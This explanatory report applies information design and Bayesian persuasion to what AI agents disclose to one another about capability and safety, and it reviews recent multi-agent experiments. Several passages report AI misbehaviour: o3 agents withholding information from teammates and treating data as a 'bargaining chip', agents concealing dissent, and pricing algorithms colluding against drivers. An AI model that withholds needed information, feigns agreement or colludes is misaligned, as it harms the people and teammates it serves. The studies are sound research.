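# Information design for AI agents: what they should tell one another about capability and safety

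## What agents could tell one another, and what a disclosure policy is

Information design is a branch of economics about influencing what people do by choosing what they know. The designer cannot change anyone's options or payoffs, or give orders. In the set-up in *Information Design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2019), the designer picks a rule for handing out information, and everyone then does whatever looks best to them. Economists have applied the framework to bank stress tests, the disclosure of students' grades and traffic routing.

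In this report, an AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that plans a step, carries it out with software tools, observes the result and repeats the cycle. When several agents work together, each will hold information that the others lack about what it can do and about dangers it has come across. Somebody has to decide how much of that information the agents share.

### An orchestrator, two workers and a scanner

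Suppose a company has a bug in its payment software. An orchestrator (an agent that assigns tasks to other agents) splits the job. Worker A writes the fix and worker B tests it. Both call the same tool, a scanner that checks code for security flaws.

The company might run all of this itself, or it might run only the orchestrator, hire the workers from two vendors and rent the scanner from a third. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, distinguishes deployments where one organisation governs every agent, where several organisations share a set of rules, and where agents interact in the open with no common authority. In mid-2026 the first kind was still the usual one. The firms consulted for the framework rarely connected agents by design, and the main exception was coding agents that start up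 workers to handle sub-tasks in parallel. Some customer-service systems also had a router that sent each query to a specialist agent, typically with the entire context, so full sharing was the default.

Here is what each component in the payment example could reveal.

| | Capability information | Safety information |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Budget, deadline, which permissions it can pass on | Past incidents with a worker or tool, results of checks on delivered work |
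| Worker A or B | Skills, tools it can call, files it may edit, error rate on similar tasks | A vulnerability in the payment code, a shortcut the other worker took, scanner output that contains planted instructions |
| Scanner | Languages it covers, speed, rate of false alarms | Unpatched flaws of its own, results of its last security test, signs that someone has stolen an access key |

Capability information is about what an agent or tool can do. Safety information is about risks, including vulnerabilities, signs of compromise, misconduct, and test results that bear on them. The distinction depends on what the information is about, not on who could exploit it, so a list of the files worker A may edit is capability information even though an attacker could use it.

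An orchestrator needs some of the information in the left-hand column. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, argue that a delegating agent must have a good model of what the recipient can do. Without one, a strong delegator may overestimate the recipient and hand over a task that is too hard, and the recipient, trained to be agreeable, may not object.

Agents already have a standard channel for describing themselves to one another: Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google released in 2025 and that more than 150 organisations now support. Each agent on it publishes an "agent card", a small file at a fixed web address. According to Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, the card gives the agent's identity, its skills, where to reach it and how to log in, but not its tools, memory, underlying model or plan. Routing agents read the skills entry when they decide where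 to send work, and Ghumare compares the examples in it to product copy. The agent's own provider writes these examples, which is one reason to worry about whether agents report honestly.

Safety information is much scarcer. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, searched the public documentation of 30 widely used agents and found nothing for 135 of 240 safety-related entries (about 56%), compared with 227 of all 1,350 entries (about 17%). Only four agents came with safety evaluations of the agent itself. The index covers only what developers tell the public, so firms may share more in private. But an orchestrator choosing between unfamiliar workers would have little safety information to compare.

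Publishing more also carries risks. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes giving agents IDs that could show their certifications and help investigators after an incident, but notes that attackers could use the IDs to target particular agents and their users.

### From a test result to a disclosure policy

Suppose the orchestrator is deciding whether to hire worker A but doesn't know whether A can do the job. An unknown fact that matters for a decision is called the *state*. Here the state is either capable or not capable. The *prior* is the probability of each value before any evidence comes in. If 30% of the workers on the market are capable, the prior probability that A is capable is 30%.

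Now A's vendor runs a test. Every capable worker passes it, and so do 20% of the others. The result is a *private signal*, meaning evidence about the state that one party has and the rest lack. If the vendor passes the result on, the orchestrator can update by Bayes' rule, which divides the probability of "capable and passed" by the probability of "passed":

P(capable | pass) = 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.20) = 0.30 / 0.44 ≈ 68%

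Out of 100 workers, 30 are capable and all 30 pass. Of the other 70, 14 pass. So 30 of the 44 workers who pass are capable, which puts the probability that a passing worker is capable at 68%. No capable worker fails, so a fail lowers the probability to zero. The average over the two results is still 30% (0.44 × 68% plus 0.56 × 0). The average stays the same for any honest source of information and any agent that updates correctly, so if some results raise the probability, others must lower it.

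A *disclosure policy* is a rule, fixed in advance, that determines which message each agent receives in each state. The rule may involve chance and may depend on private signals as well as the state. Bergemann and Morris point out that the designer never has to know the state. A doctor who chooses a diagnostic test doesn't know what is wrong with the patient, but the choice of test determines how the result depends on the illness. The vendor is in the same position, because it sees test results but not competence.

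If the vendor discloses nothing, the orchestrator's estimate that a worker is capable stays at 30%. If the vendor shares every test result, the estimate rises to 68% for a worker that passed and falls to zero for one that failed. *Partial disclosure* covers everything in between. The vendor might send the message "cleared" for every worker that passed and for a randomly chosen quarter of those that failed. Then 58 workers in 100 are cleared (44 passes and 14 fails), and 30 of them are capable, so a cleared worker has about a 52% chance of being capable. The message is less precise than the test result, but it doesn't deceive an orchestrator that knows the rule.

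That last condition matters because, once the results are in, the vendor would like to clear every worker. If it can, all 100 workers get the label, and a sensible orchestrator goes back to 30%. *Commitment* is the designer's ability to keep to the policy after learning the state (or, as here, a signal of it). In the formal model, the designer chooses the rule before the state is settled. This separates information design from ordinary talk, where an informed party chooses its words afterwards. Bergemann and Morris accept that the assumption "may be problematic in many settings" and defend it as a benchmark. It is arguably more realistic for software than for people, because an operator can build the rule into the code that routes messages and let others inspect it. A vendor that can edit its agent's card at any time has not made such a commitment.

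Partial disclosure can involve chance, but more often it means using coarser categories, such as an error-rate band instead of the exact figure. *DarkForest* (2026), a method for combining the answers of several language-model agents, gives its coordinator candidate answers, confidence values and measures of uncertainty, but normally withholds the agents' full chains of reasoning. Reid and colleagues describe a cross-company example, a 2025 trial by the payments network Swift in which 13 banks improved their fraud detection by sharing fraud patterns but not customer data.

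### Telling everyone, or telling one

A policy can also disclose more to some agents than to others. Under *public disclosure* every agent receives the same message, and under *private disclosure* each may receive a different one. A2A allows both. Anyone can fetch an agent's ordinary card, and Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, the reference documentation for the protocol's data types, describes an optional extended card for authenticated callers.

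The scanner example shows why the choice of recipient matters. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an attacker has compromised the scanner. Either worker can check its output by hand, which lowers that worker's payoff by 1 but protects both workers. If the scanner is compromised and neither worker checks, each worker's payoff falls by 3.

Each worker's best choice now depends on what the other does, so the prediction has to cover both. The usual prediction is an *equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone. If nobody tells the workers anything, each faces an expected loss of 0.3 from leaving the scanner unchecked, which is less than the cost of checking. Neither checks, and together they lose 0.6 on average.

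Suppose the operator learns for certain whether the scanner is compromised and warns both workers whenever it is. There are two equilibria in which exactly one worker checks, and either would be fine, but the workers haven't been told which of them should check. Each may leave it to the other, or both may check. The operator can avoid this problem by privately warning only B. A hears nothing, still puts the risk at 10% and never finds it worthwhile to check. B can work this out, so B checks when warned. The average cost drops to 0.1, the lowest any policy can reach in this example, without relying on luck or a convention about who checks.

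The example is deliberately simple. A public message that included "B should check" would work as well, provided B had no better option than to comply (the *obedience constraint*). The example also assumes that a message sent to B stays with B, which may not be true in real systems. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) points out that agents read and write shared memory, call tools and message each other directly, so a value disclosed once can reach other agents simply because of how the system is connected. A designer who wants private disclosure has to examine those connections as well as the list of recipients.

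### Better for whom

B may object to the private warning because, although it lowers the total cost, B bears all of that cost and A bears none. The vendor's vague label also has uneven effects. If the orchestrator hires any worker that is more likely than not to be capable, the label places 58 workers in 100, while the plain test result would place 44. All 14 additional workers are incapable. The vendor gains and the orchestrator loses, so which policy is better depends on whose benefit counts.

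The information could belong to a single agent or to the person it acts for. In December 2025 Anthropic ran Project Deal, a week-long marketplace in which Claude agents bought and sold for about seventy people. The agents closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000 in total. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) takes Project Deal as the starting point for a study of what bargaining agents should see. It describes a buyer who hopes to pay $500 but would go up to $1,000. The buyer's agent needs the higher figure to know when to walk away, but a seller's agent that saw this figure would learn how far it could raise the price. One remedy is to give the exact figures to a *mediator*, a third party that proposes a deal without passing them on.

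The objective could be the total benefit to all the agents, such as their combined gains from trade. Or it could be the benefit to the operator, who may care about running costs as well as results. The objective in *DarkForest* is of this second kind. It adds up the expected error in the final answer, a penalty for each token the agents exchange, and a penalty for exposing information that could contaminate later decisions. (The method doesn't solve this problem exactly, and the contamination penalty is only conceptual.) Under such an objective, sharing everything can be worse than sharing less, even when every agent wants the same thing.

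A disclosure policy may also harm outsiders, who have no say in it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) reviews evidence that pricing algorithms in the German petrol market adapted their strategies to collude, at the expense of drivers. A policy that helped such algorithms learn each other's intentions could benefit every agent and operator involved while harming everyone who buys petrol.

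Who designs a disclosure policy tends to determine whom it benefits, at least at first. When one company runs the whole system, it can set the policy alone and impose it on every agent. On a shared platform, the operator sets the rules or the members agree on them, and each firm still decides what its own agents volunteer. In open settings, nobody sets a common policy, and each agent's owner chooses what to reveal within the defaults of protocols such as A2A.

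### When holding something back could help

Silence and full sharing are the two policies that need no designing. The question is when partial disclosure beats both of them.

There is a strong presumption against withholding information. As Erdogan and colleagues note, a classic result by the statistician David Blackwell implies that an optimal decision-maker acting alone cannot lose from additional information, because it could always ignore it and act as before. Any case for withholding must therefore rest on something this argument leaves out. The scanner example has two decision-makers, and the extra message to A could do harm because it changed what B could expect of A.

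*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* treats unequal information as a danger because it can lead agents with the same goal to miscoordinate and raises the risk of conflict between agents that compete. The remedy may depend on whether the agents share a goal. Two workers with one employer have no strategic reason to keep secrets from each other, but a buyer's agent has a strong reason to keep some from the seller.

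A disclosure policy also depends on the information being true. The calculation with the vendor's test assumed that the result was accurate. If the vendor could invent results, or a worker overrated its own skill, the calculation would be wrong whatever the policy. It also matters who receives the information. A warning about a flaw in the payment code is useful to the worker who will patch it, but equally useful to an attacker who controls the other worker.

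The theory's assumption that fits AI agents least well is that they respond as it predicts. Every number above is calculated for an orchestrator that applies Bayes' rule and workers that reason their way to an equilibrium. Language models learned their behaviour in training, and they may read "cleared" as praise rather than as 52%. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* reports that most work on information design covers a single designer who influences a single agent, a setting called Bayesian persuasion, and that much remains to be done before the techniques scale to agents based on language models. The Cooperative AI Foundation's call for research proposals, *Information Asymmetries and Transparency*, lists scaling automated information design to more complex agents, including language-model agents, as work the foundation would like to fund.

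## Agents that share one goal

Suppose one company runs the orchestrator and both workers in the payment example, and all three agents have only the company's goal, a working fix at low cost. None of them gains by misleading the others, so the obvious policy is to let every agent see everything. For ideal agents, there is a proof that the best possible result under this policy is at least as good as under any other. The proof starts with a single decision-maker and Blackwell's theorem, which dates from the early 1950s.

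Blackwell compared sources of information about the same state. Anyone who has a signal can blur it by merging some of its values or adding random noise, and the result is called a *garbling*. The vendor's "cleared" label is a garbling of the test result because it grouped some workers that failed with those that passed.

Suppose that hiring a capable worker adds 1 to the orchestrator's payoff and hiring an incapable one subtracts 1. With no information about individual workers, the orchestrator hires nobody and its payoff is 0. With the label, it hires 58 of every 100 workers, of whom 30 are capable, for a payoff of 30 − 28 = 2. With the exact results, it hires the 44 that passed, of whom 30 are capable, for a payoff of 30 − 14 = 16.

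Even without this arithmetic, the exact results must be worth at least 2, because an orchestrator that has them can reproduce the mix of workers it would get from the label. It does this by hiring every worker that passed and a random quarter of the rest. It does better by leaving out the workers that failed.

The theorem also has a converse. If signal X serves a decision-maker at least as well as signal Y in every possible decision, then Y must be a garbling of X. Many pairs of signals can't be ranked this way. For example, a speed test and an accuracy test suit different jobs, and neither is better for every job. But full disclosure always ranks highest, because every other policy is a garbling of it.

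### From one decision-maker to a team

Economists call a group a *team* when its members have identical payoffs but see different things and control different actions. Marschak and Radner studied how such a group should divide up its decisions and its information, first in *Economic Theory of Teams. Chapter 2* (1958) and later in a book.

Blackwell's imitation argument also applies to teams. Under any disclosure policy, the team has a best plan, which gives each agent a rule for turning the message it receives into an action. If every agent instead sees everything, each can work out which message it would have received and act on that. The team can therefore still follow the old plan and get the same payoff, so its best plan under full sharing is at least as good.

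When messages are random, warning more workers can increase their losses if each worker randomizes separately. Suppose the operator tosses a coin whenever the scanner is compromised and warns only A or only B. The worker who is warned checks the output, for a loss of 1. Now suppose the operator warns both workers, and each tosses its own coin to decide whether it would have been the one warned. A quarter of the time neither checks and they lose 6 between them, a quarter of the time both check and they lose 2, and half the time one checks and they lose 1. The average loss is 0.25 × 6 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5, compared with 1 under the original policy.

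To copy that policy, the workers need to see the same coin flip. *Signaling and mediation in games with common interests* (Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya, 2010) deals with teams of two. *Zero-Sum Games Involving Teams Against Teams* (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2022) extends Blackwell's ranking to teams of any finite size by allowing a "correlated garbling", in which the members blur their signals using shared randomness. Software agents can easily share randomness by reading the same random number.

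A team can do just as well without the coin, though. *Role of Externally Provided Randomness in Stochastic Teams and Zero-sum Team Games* (Meshram, 2021) shows that randomness unrelated to the state cannot improve a team's best result. The payoff from a random plan is an average over the possible draws, and at least one draw does no worse than the average, so the team can fix that draw in advance. In the example, "B always checks" loses the team 1 when the scanner is compromised, the same as the coin does.

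All of this depends on the agents having the same payoffs. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel warn that the argument about ignoring unwanted information doesn't apply to games between parties with different goals, because the other players will respond to what a player knows.

### What it costs to send everything

The proof also assumes that communication takes no time or resources, although Marschak and Radner themselves analysed the trade-off between complete and timely information, according to *A Theory of Information Architecture for Networked Decisions* (2026). Every message between language-model agents uses tokens and takes up room in the recipient's context. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) points out that the constraints that lead people to split work among several agents often make full sharing infeasible too.

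Sending less need not hurt if the agents send the right thing. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, consider one agent that holds a table of yes-or-no entries and another that knows which entry matters. If the table has 64 entries and its holder has to speak first, a reliable message takes on the order of 64 bits, since any entry could turn out to be the one. If the other agent asks first, the question takes 6 bits and the answer takes 1. With messages capped at 64 tokens, two small open models answered all 100 test cases correctly by asking first. When the table holder sent whatever fitted, they got 74. (A more compact way of writing the table removed the difference for tables of this size.)

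Agents can save bandwidth by sending conclusions instead of evidence, but this can leave out information the other agents need. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* describes exchanging only proposed actions as the natural low-bandwidth alternative. In an example from Chu and Shen, one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered and another knows which one arrived. Both types are equally likely, so each agent honestly puts the chance of a match at 50%, whatever it has seen. They learn nothing by exchanging these estimates, but would know whether the right connector arrived if they exchanged the connector types.

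In a larger version of that task, Chu and Shen combined the agents' probabilities by the best available formula and got 44 of 60 cases right. A model that read the underlying specifications got all 60. Probabilities are enough when the agents' observations are independent once the state is known, as with three separate sensors on one machine. In that case, the same formula recovered the exact answer. An operator whose agents share only verdicts is therefore choosing partial disclosure, perhaps without meaning to, and should check whether the agents' observations are independent in this way.

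### The best outcome and the one agents settle on

Even if sending messages uses no resources, the proof has a gap, because it compares the best plans that two policies allow, and agents that choose separately may not reach the highest payoff. Lehrer and colleagues explicitly define one information structure as better than another if the *highest* payoff a solution can reach under it is at least as high.

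A small game shows how this can go wrong. Two workers each decide whether to build on the standard version of a library (S) or the new one (Z). In state A the new version works and in state B it is broken, and the two states are equally likely. Both workers always receive the same payoff:

| | Partner chooses S | Partner chooses Z |
|---|---|---|
| **Choose S** | 3 | 1.2 |
| **Choose Z** | 1.2 | 2 in state A, 0 in state B |

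If the workers don't know the state, both choosing Z is worth 1 on average. A worker whose partner chooses Z does better with S, which is worth 1.2. If the partner chooses S, S is worth 3 and Z is worth 1.2. S is the better choice either way, so both workers choose it and get 3.

If both workers are told the state, nothing changes in state B. In state A, a worker whose partner chooses Z earns 2 by matching and 1.2 by switching to S, so it stays with Z. Both choosing Z is then an equilibrium, alongside both choosing S. If the workers settle on Z, they earn 2 in state A and 3 in state B, an average of 2.5. Accurate, free information has lowered their average by 0.5, even though they share the same goal.

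Team theorists call such a set of strategies *person-by-person optimal*, meaning that no member can improve the result by changing strategy alone, but several could by changing together. The workers could ignore what they have learned, as Blackwell's decision-maker can, but both would have to do so, because a worker that ignored it alone would lose 0.8.

In state A, S has the higher expected payoff for any worker that thinks its partner has more than a 4/13 (about 31%) chance of choosing S. Two workers with no expectations about each other would probably both choose S. For both to choose Z, each needs some reason to expect the other to choose it, such as a habit from earlier jobs or training that favoured the newest version of everything.

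One remedy is to withhold the state. A vague hint would also be safe, because Z is an equilibrium only when the workers put the probability of state A at 60% or more (2 × 0.6 = 1.2). The operator can also tell both workers to use S. Each does best by complying if it expects the other to comply, so the instruction satisfies the obedience constraint and the operator doesn't have to hide anything.

The instruction is also the safer habit. Silence is harmless in this game only because S happens to be the right choice in both states, which makes knowing the state useless. If both choosing Z yielded 4 in state A instead of 2, informed workers could get 4 in state A and 3 in the other state, an average of 3.5, while uninformed workers could average at most 3.

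### Free sharing that does not happen

If the theory described language models well, agents that share one goal and can message each other without penalty would pass on everything useful. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tests this in a very easy setting. Ten copies of a model play for twenty rounds. They start with 100 pieces of information divided among them, and each agent always has two tasks, each requiring four particular pieces. A public directory lists who holds each piece. Agents can request pieces, send them and submit tasks as often as they like. Sending carries no penalty, and the sender keeps its own copy.

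Each agent's prompt includes an instruction to cooperate and maximise the revenue of the whole system. But each agent earns revenue only from the tasks it submits, so the shared goal is in the instruction and not in the individual payoffs. A purely selfish agent would have no reason either to share or to refuse.

Yadav and colleagues tested eight models from 2025. They use as the ceiling the roughly 204 tasks completed by a simple program that requests every missing piece, answers every request and submits every finished task. They also ran versions in which software made all the requests or supplied all the answers, and versions that gave agents a small bonus for sharing or hid the other agents' progress. The first three columns below give tasks completed as a share of the ceiling, and the last two give the change from normal play.

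| Model | Normal play | Requests automated | Answers automated | Sharing bonus | Others' progress hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% | +1% | +1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% | −5% | −15% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% | +20% | +29% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% | +47% | +26% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% | +75% | +49% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% | +10% | +4% |
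| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% | +191% | +22% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% | +20% | +114% |

OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the ceiling, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. General capability had almost no correlation with the result across the eight models, but eight is too few to establish much.

The automated versions help show where o3 failed. When software answered every request, o3 reached 95%, so it knew how to ask for information and submit its work. When software made the requests and the agents answered them, o3 managed only 15%. Yadav and colleagues conclude that its agents were withholding information. The agents' private notes support this. About 39% of o3's notes contained language about withholding or leverage. In one, it called a piece of data "a great bargaining chip", although the setting had no market and nothing to bargain for. None of the notes from Gemini-2.5-Pro or Claude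 Sonnet 4 contained language about withholding or leverage.

The same diagnosis fits o3-mini less well. Automating its requests cut its score from 50% to 17%, yet only 0.1% of its notes contained such language. Its agents still answered 77% of requests in that condition, but they submitted only 61% of the tasks for which they already held every piece, down from 95% in normal play. Part of what looks like a refusal to share may therefore be trouble handling the volume of automatic requests.

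Small changes helped a good deal. A $1,000 bonus for each piece sent, a tenth of the value of a task, raised the number of tasks o3 completed from 34 to 100, still only half the ceiling. Telling GPT-5-mini in the prompt to ask for what it needs, send what others ask for, and submit when ready doubled its output.

The last column shows the experiment's closest test of information design. Yadav and colleagues removed the board that showed each agent's revenue, and GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini and o3-mini all improved noticeably. They suggest that the comparison had pushed some models into competing. Claude Sonnet 4 got 15% worse, possibly because it had been using the board to coordinate, though the margins of error overlap. The same change removed public system messages and the agents' record of their own earlier thoughts, so any of the three removals could explain the results. At most, the results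 support hiding the revenue board from certain models, and they give no reason to hide information that the tasks require.

### Facts that only one agent holds

The agents in that experiment could look up who had what. Sharing well is harder when nobody knows which facts matter. Psychologists study this problem with *hidden profile* tasks. In these tasks, the facts that everyone has favour the wrong option, while the facts that individual members hold favour the right one when combined.

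*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) gives the example of four agents choosing where to evacuate a town. One destination lies across a bridge, another through a tunnel, and the third is a hilltop school that sounds unappealing. One agent knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. These facts rule out the bridge only in combination. The other two agents know facts about a supply truck and a fire that together rule out the tunnel.

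*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, August 2026) reported a test of this kind on Anthropic's own models. Groups of four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job, and then voted. Anthropic ran 400 episodes per model. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups of the other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was correct close to 100% of the time.

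Most of the groups were right less than half the time, which is worse than chance. The shared facts favored the wrong answer, and discussion failed to correct the error. The result for Mythos 5 suggests that this is a weakness of particular models more than of language models in general. Anthropic reports that performance rose with general ability, and that the models understand in the abstract that consensus isn't proof but don't act on it unprompted. It also cautions against simply training agents to trust a lone dissenter, because some models in a separate test already trusted lying sources too readily.

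Li and colleagues found a similar gap across 65 tasks and 15 models from several companies. Groups averaged 30% accuracy, while single agents with all the facts averaged 81%. The best model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, reached 67% in groups. People struggle with such tasks too. On three of them, human groups got 39% right after discussion, compared with 60% for people who had every fact from the start. On the same three tasks, GPT-4.1 scored 23% in groups and 73% when it had every fact.

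The agents used the critical facts well once any agent mentioned them, but they rarely asked what the others might know. Nobody had told them that their information differed, although the theory assumes that every team member knows this. But the failures persisted under several prompts, so adding a line to the instructions may not be enough to prevent them.

An agent may also see that the group is wrong and keep quiet. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, asked agents for their answers twice, once in the discussion and once in a separate query that promised nobody else would see the reply. They use three rates to predict whether a correct minority can win over a group:

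- *c*, how often an agent that disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer anyway
- *a*, how often an agent that has done so also gives that answer in private
- γ, the net rate at which visible disagreement moves agents towards the right answer

The correct minority gains agents through honest dissent at a rate of (1 − c)γ and loses them through conformity at a rate of ca, so it grows only if c < γ/(γ + a). With γ = 0.6 and a = 0.5, the threshold is about 55%. If agents hide their disagreement more often than that, a group that starts out mostly wrong stays that way.

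Measurements on nine models fitted the prediction. The further a model's rate of withholding rose above its own threshold, the less its groups gained from discussion. Telling agents to value cohesion raised the rate, and telling them to answer honestly lowered it. But when Mansuri and colleagues forced agents to state their private answers every time, only one of four models improved. The other three had already been saying what they thought, but they had privately adopted the majority's view. Models that reasoned before answering were particularly prone to adopting that view, and their groups did better with reasoning switched off.

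Other recent benchmarks also suggest that agents need more than communication to succeed. In *SILO-BENCH* (2026), agents communicated actively but failed to turn the information they exchanged into correct results, and no group of more than 50 agents solved any of the hardest tasks. *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (2026) attributes failures in joint decisions partly to poor exchange of information and partly to weak reasoning and mathematics, which no disclosure policy would fix.

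### Messages that get in the way

Hidden profile tasks are artificial, since someone has arranged the facts to mislead. *TeamGym* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) takes its problems from real contracts, company filings, medical papers and software. For each problem, it identifies a set of facts that together are enough for a correct decision but leave it in doubt if any one is removed. Across eight models and twelve collections of documents, a team whose members held these facts between them had a success rate 22.9 percentage points lower than one model that held them all. The team's rate fell by another 19.9 points when the agents had to find their facts in the source documents. An agent cannot share a fact it hasn't noticed, a difficulty the classical theory leaves out.

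One of Park and colleagues' experiments does support sending less. It used 44 tax problems in which one agent held all but one of the necessary facts and another held the last. The other agents had none of these facts but had extracts from the source documents. All the agents reported at once to a final decision-maker, which got 21% of the problems right. When the researchers deleted the messages from the agents that had no necessary facts and changed nothing else, the success rate rose to 69%. When those agents had no extracts, deleting their messages made no significant difference.

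Blackwell's ideal decision-maker could never gain from such a deletion, because it would already have ignored the useless messages. The models in this test evidently couldn't ignore them. Park and colleagues can't tell whether the extra messages misled the decision-maker or only made the important ones harder to pick out. Either way, the result supports partial disclosure among agents that want the same thing.

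This case is hard to act on, however, because the experimenters knew which agents held the necessary facts, and an operator usually won't. In a hidden profile task, the decisive fact comes from a single agent and contradicts what the other agents are saying, so a filter that removes whatever looks irrelevant or inconsistent might remove that fact.

The problem may also shrink as models get better at reading. When Chu and Shen sent one of their small models a complete table of 1,024 entries, it looked up the right entry in 22 of 25 cases. Given the same messages and more room to reason, it was right in all 25. It had also been right in all 25 when sent only the requested entry, so an operator could either choose the message better or give the model more room to reason.

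### Getting the facts across

Most of the losses in these experiments come from facts that agents didn't send, didn't notice or didn't use. An operator whose agents share a goal should therefore usually try to improve how they share information before looking for information to withhold.

If the facts fit into one context and permissions allow it, the simplest fix is to give them all to one agent and let it decide. In Anthropic's test, an agent with all the facts scored close to 100%, while most groups scored below 40%. If the work has to stay divided, the operator can automate sharing instead of letting the agents decide whether to share. In the experiment by Yadav and colleagues, software that answered requests automatically raised o3's performance from 17% to 95% of the ceiling. It helped GPT-4.1-mini little and made Gemini-2.5-Flash slightly worse, because both models had trouble asking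 for the right things.

An orchestrator also needs enough information to choose its questions. On the financial problems in *TeamGym*, letting agents speak in turn worked better than having a coordinator question them one at a time, and the gap grew from 18 points to 31 when one agent held most of the facts. The coordinator had seen only a general description of that agent and tended to ask it a narrow question, which drew out only a fraction of its facts. Park and colleagues then added labels naming the topics on which the agent held facts, without revealing the facts, along with an instruction to report on each topic. This removed more than half of the increase in the gap. The labels are a form of capability information, and disclosing them helped the agents share the facts themselves.

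Training can also improve sharing. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) rewards agents for offering or requesting information that helps a teammate find the right answer, and reports that the agents then shared more and made better use of what they received. Park and colleagues rewarded only the quality of the final decision. On one set of financial problems, the model trained only in teams of two or three, but the average score of four-agent teams still rose from 26% to 41%, and the share of discussions in which every agent spoke rose from 63% to 83%. A coordinator trained on commercial contracts also learned to question every participant and kept doing so on merger agreements it had never seen, but its score on those agreements rose only from 5.1% to 5.6%.

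## Designing disclosure when agents' goals differ

An orchestrator that hires workers through a marketplace gets its information from a company with its own interests. Suppose the marketplace earns a fee of 1 for each job it places, so it wants the orchestrator to delegate whether or not the worker is capable. As before, 30% of the workers are capable, and the orchestrator gains 1 by delegating to a capable worker and loses 1 by delegating to an incapable one. It therefore delegates whenever it believes a worker is at least 50% likely to be capable.

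This is Bayesian persuasion with one designer and one receiver. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) uses the same numbers in a courtroom example. A prosecutor wants convictions, a judge wants to convict only the guilty, and 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor must report whatever the investigation finds but can choose how to investigate.

### From 30 placements to 60

If the marketplace reveals nothing, the orchestrator delegates to nobody. If it reveals which workers are capable, the orchestrator delegates to those 30 in every 100. The marketplace can do better by flagging every capable worker and a share x of the others. The probability that a flagged worker is capable is then

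0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7x)

In a pool of 30 capable and 70 incapable workers, the chance that a flagged worker is capable stays at 50% or more as long as the marketplace flags all the capable workers and at most 3/7 of the incapable ones. At that limit, it flags 30 of each, and the orchestrator hires all 60. In the courtroom version, the judge convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that 70% are innocent.

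The orchestrator knows the rule and reasons correctly. A flagged worker is equally likely to be capable or incapable, so the orchestrator has no reason to refuse. The standard model assumes that an indifferent receiver does what the designer wants. A marketplace that didn't want to rely on this assumption could flag only 40% of the incapable workers. It would then place 58 workers, each with a 52% chance of being capable, the same figures as for the vendor's "cleared" label in the payment example.

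Kamenica and Gentzkow show that two features of this policy hold much more generally. First, the receiver takes the action the designer likes least only when it is certain that action is right. Here, every unflagged worker is incapable. If a capable worker were left unflagged, the marketplace could flag it too, which would add a placement and make the flag more reliable. Second, the orchestrator is indifferent between hiring and rejecting a flagged worker. If it strictly preferred to hire, the marketplace could flag a few more incapable workers and still have them all hired.

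### Reading the best policy off a graph

The 3/7 comes from a graphical method that Kamenica (2019) explains in two steps in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*. The first step is to plot the designer's payoff against the receiver's belief, since messages affect the payoff only through the belief they produce. For the marketplace, the payoff is 0 if the orchestrator's estimate is below 50% and 1 if it is 50% or higher.

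The second step uses the fact that the receiver's beliefs must average to the prior, which is 30% here. Any set of beliefs that averages to 30% is achievable with some disclosure policy. If a policy produces two beliefs, the designer's average payoff is the height, at 30%, of the straight line between the two matching points on the graph.

Full disclosure leads to a belief of either 0% or 100%, and the line between those points has a height of 0.3 at the prior. The best line runs from 0% to 50%, where the payoff first reaches 1, and its height at the prior is 0.6. The greatest achievable height at each prior forms a curve called the concave envelope, which here equals twice the prior up to 50% and 1 from there on. The marketplace can gain from partial disclosure at any prior strictly between 0% and 50%. Above 50%, the orchestrator delegates without any information.

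The graph also shows when silence or full disclosure is best. Silence is best if the payoff curve is concave, meaning that no straight line between two points on the curve rises above it. Full disclosure is best if the curve is convex, meaning that no such line falls below it. If a designer wanted only what the orchestrator wants, its payoff would stay at 0 up to 50% and then rise in a straight line to 1 at 100%. That curve is convex, so the designer would disclose everything, as Blackwell's theorem implies.

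Suppose a marketplace also cares about its customers and values each unit of the orchestrator's payoff at w units of its own fees. Flagging one more incapable worker earns the marketplace a fee of 1 and lowers the orchestrator's payoff by 1, so the marketplace gains if w is below 1. Its best policy is therefore the same for every w that is at least 0 but below 1, and it switches to full disclosure once w exceeds 1.

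### What the receiver gets

Under full disclosure, the orchestrator's average payoff is 0.3. Under the marketplace's best policy, the orchestrator gains 0.3 from the capable workers and loses 0.3 on the incapable ones, for an average of 0, the same as if it hired nobody. The policy doubles the number of placements, but the orchestrator no longer benefits from the information.

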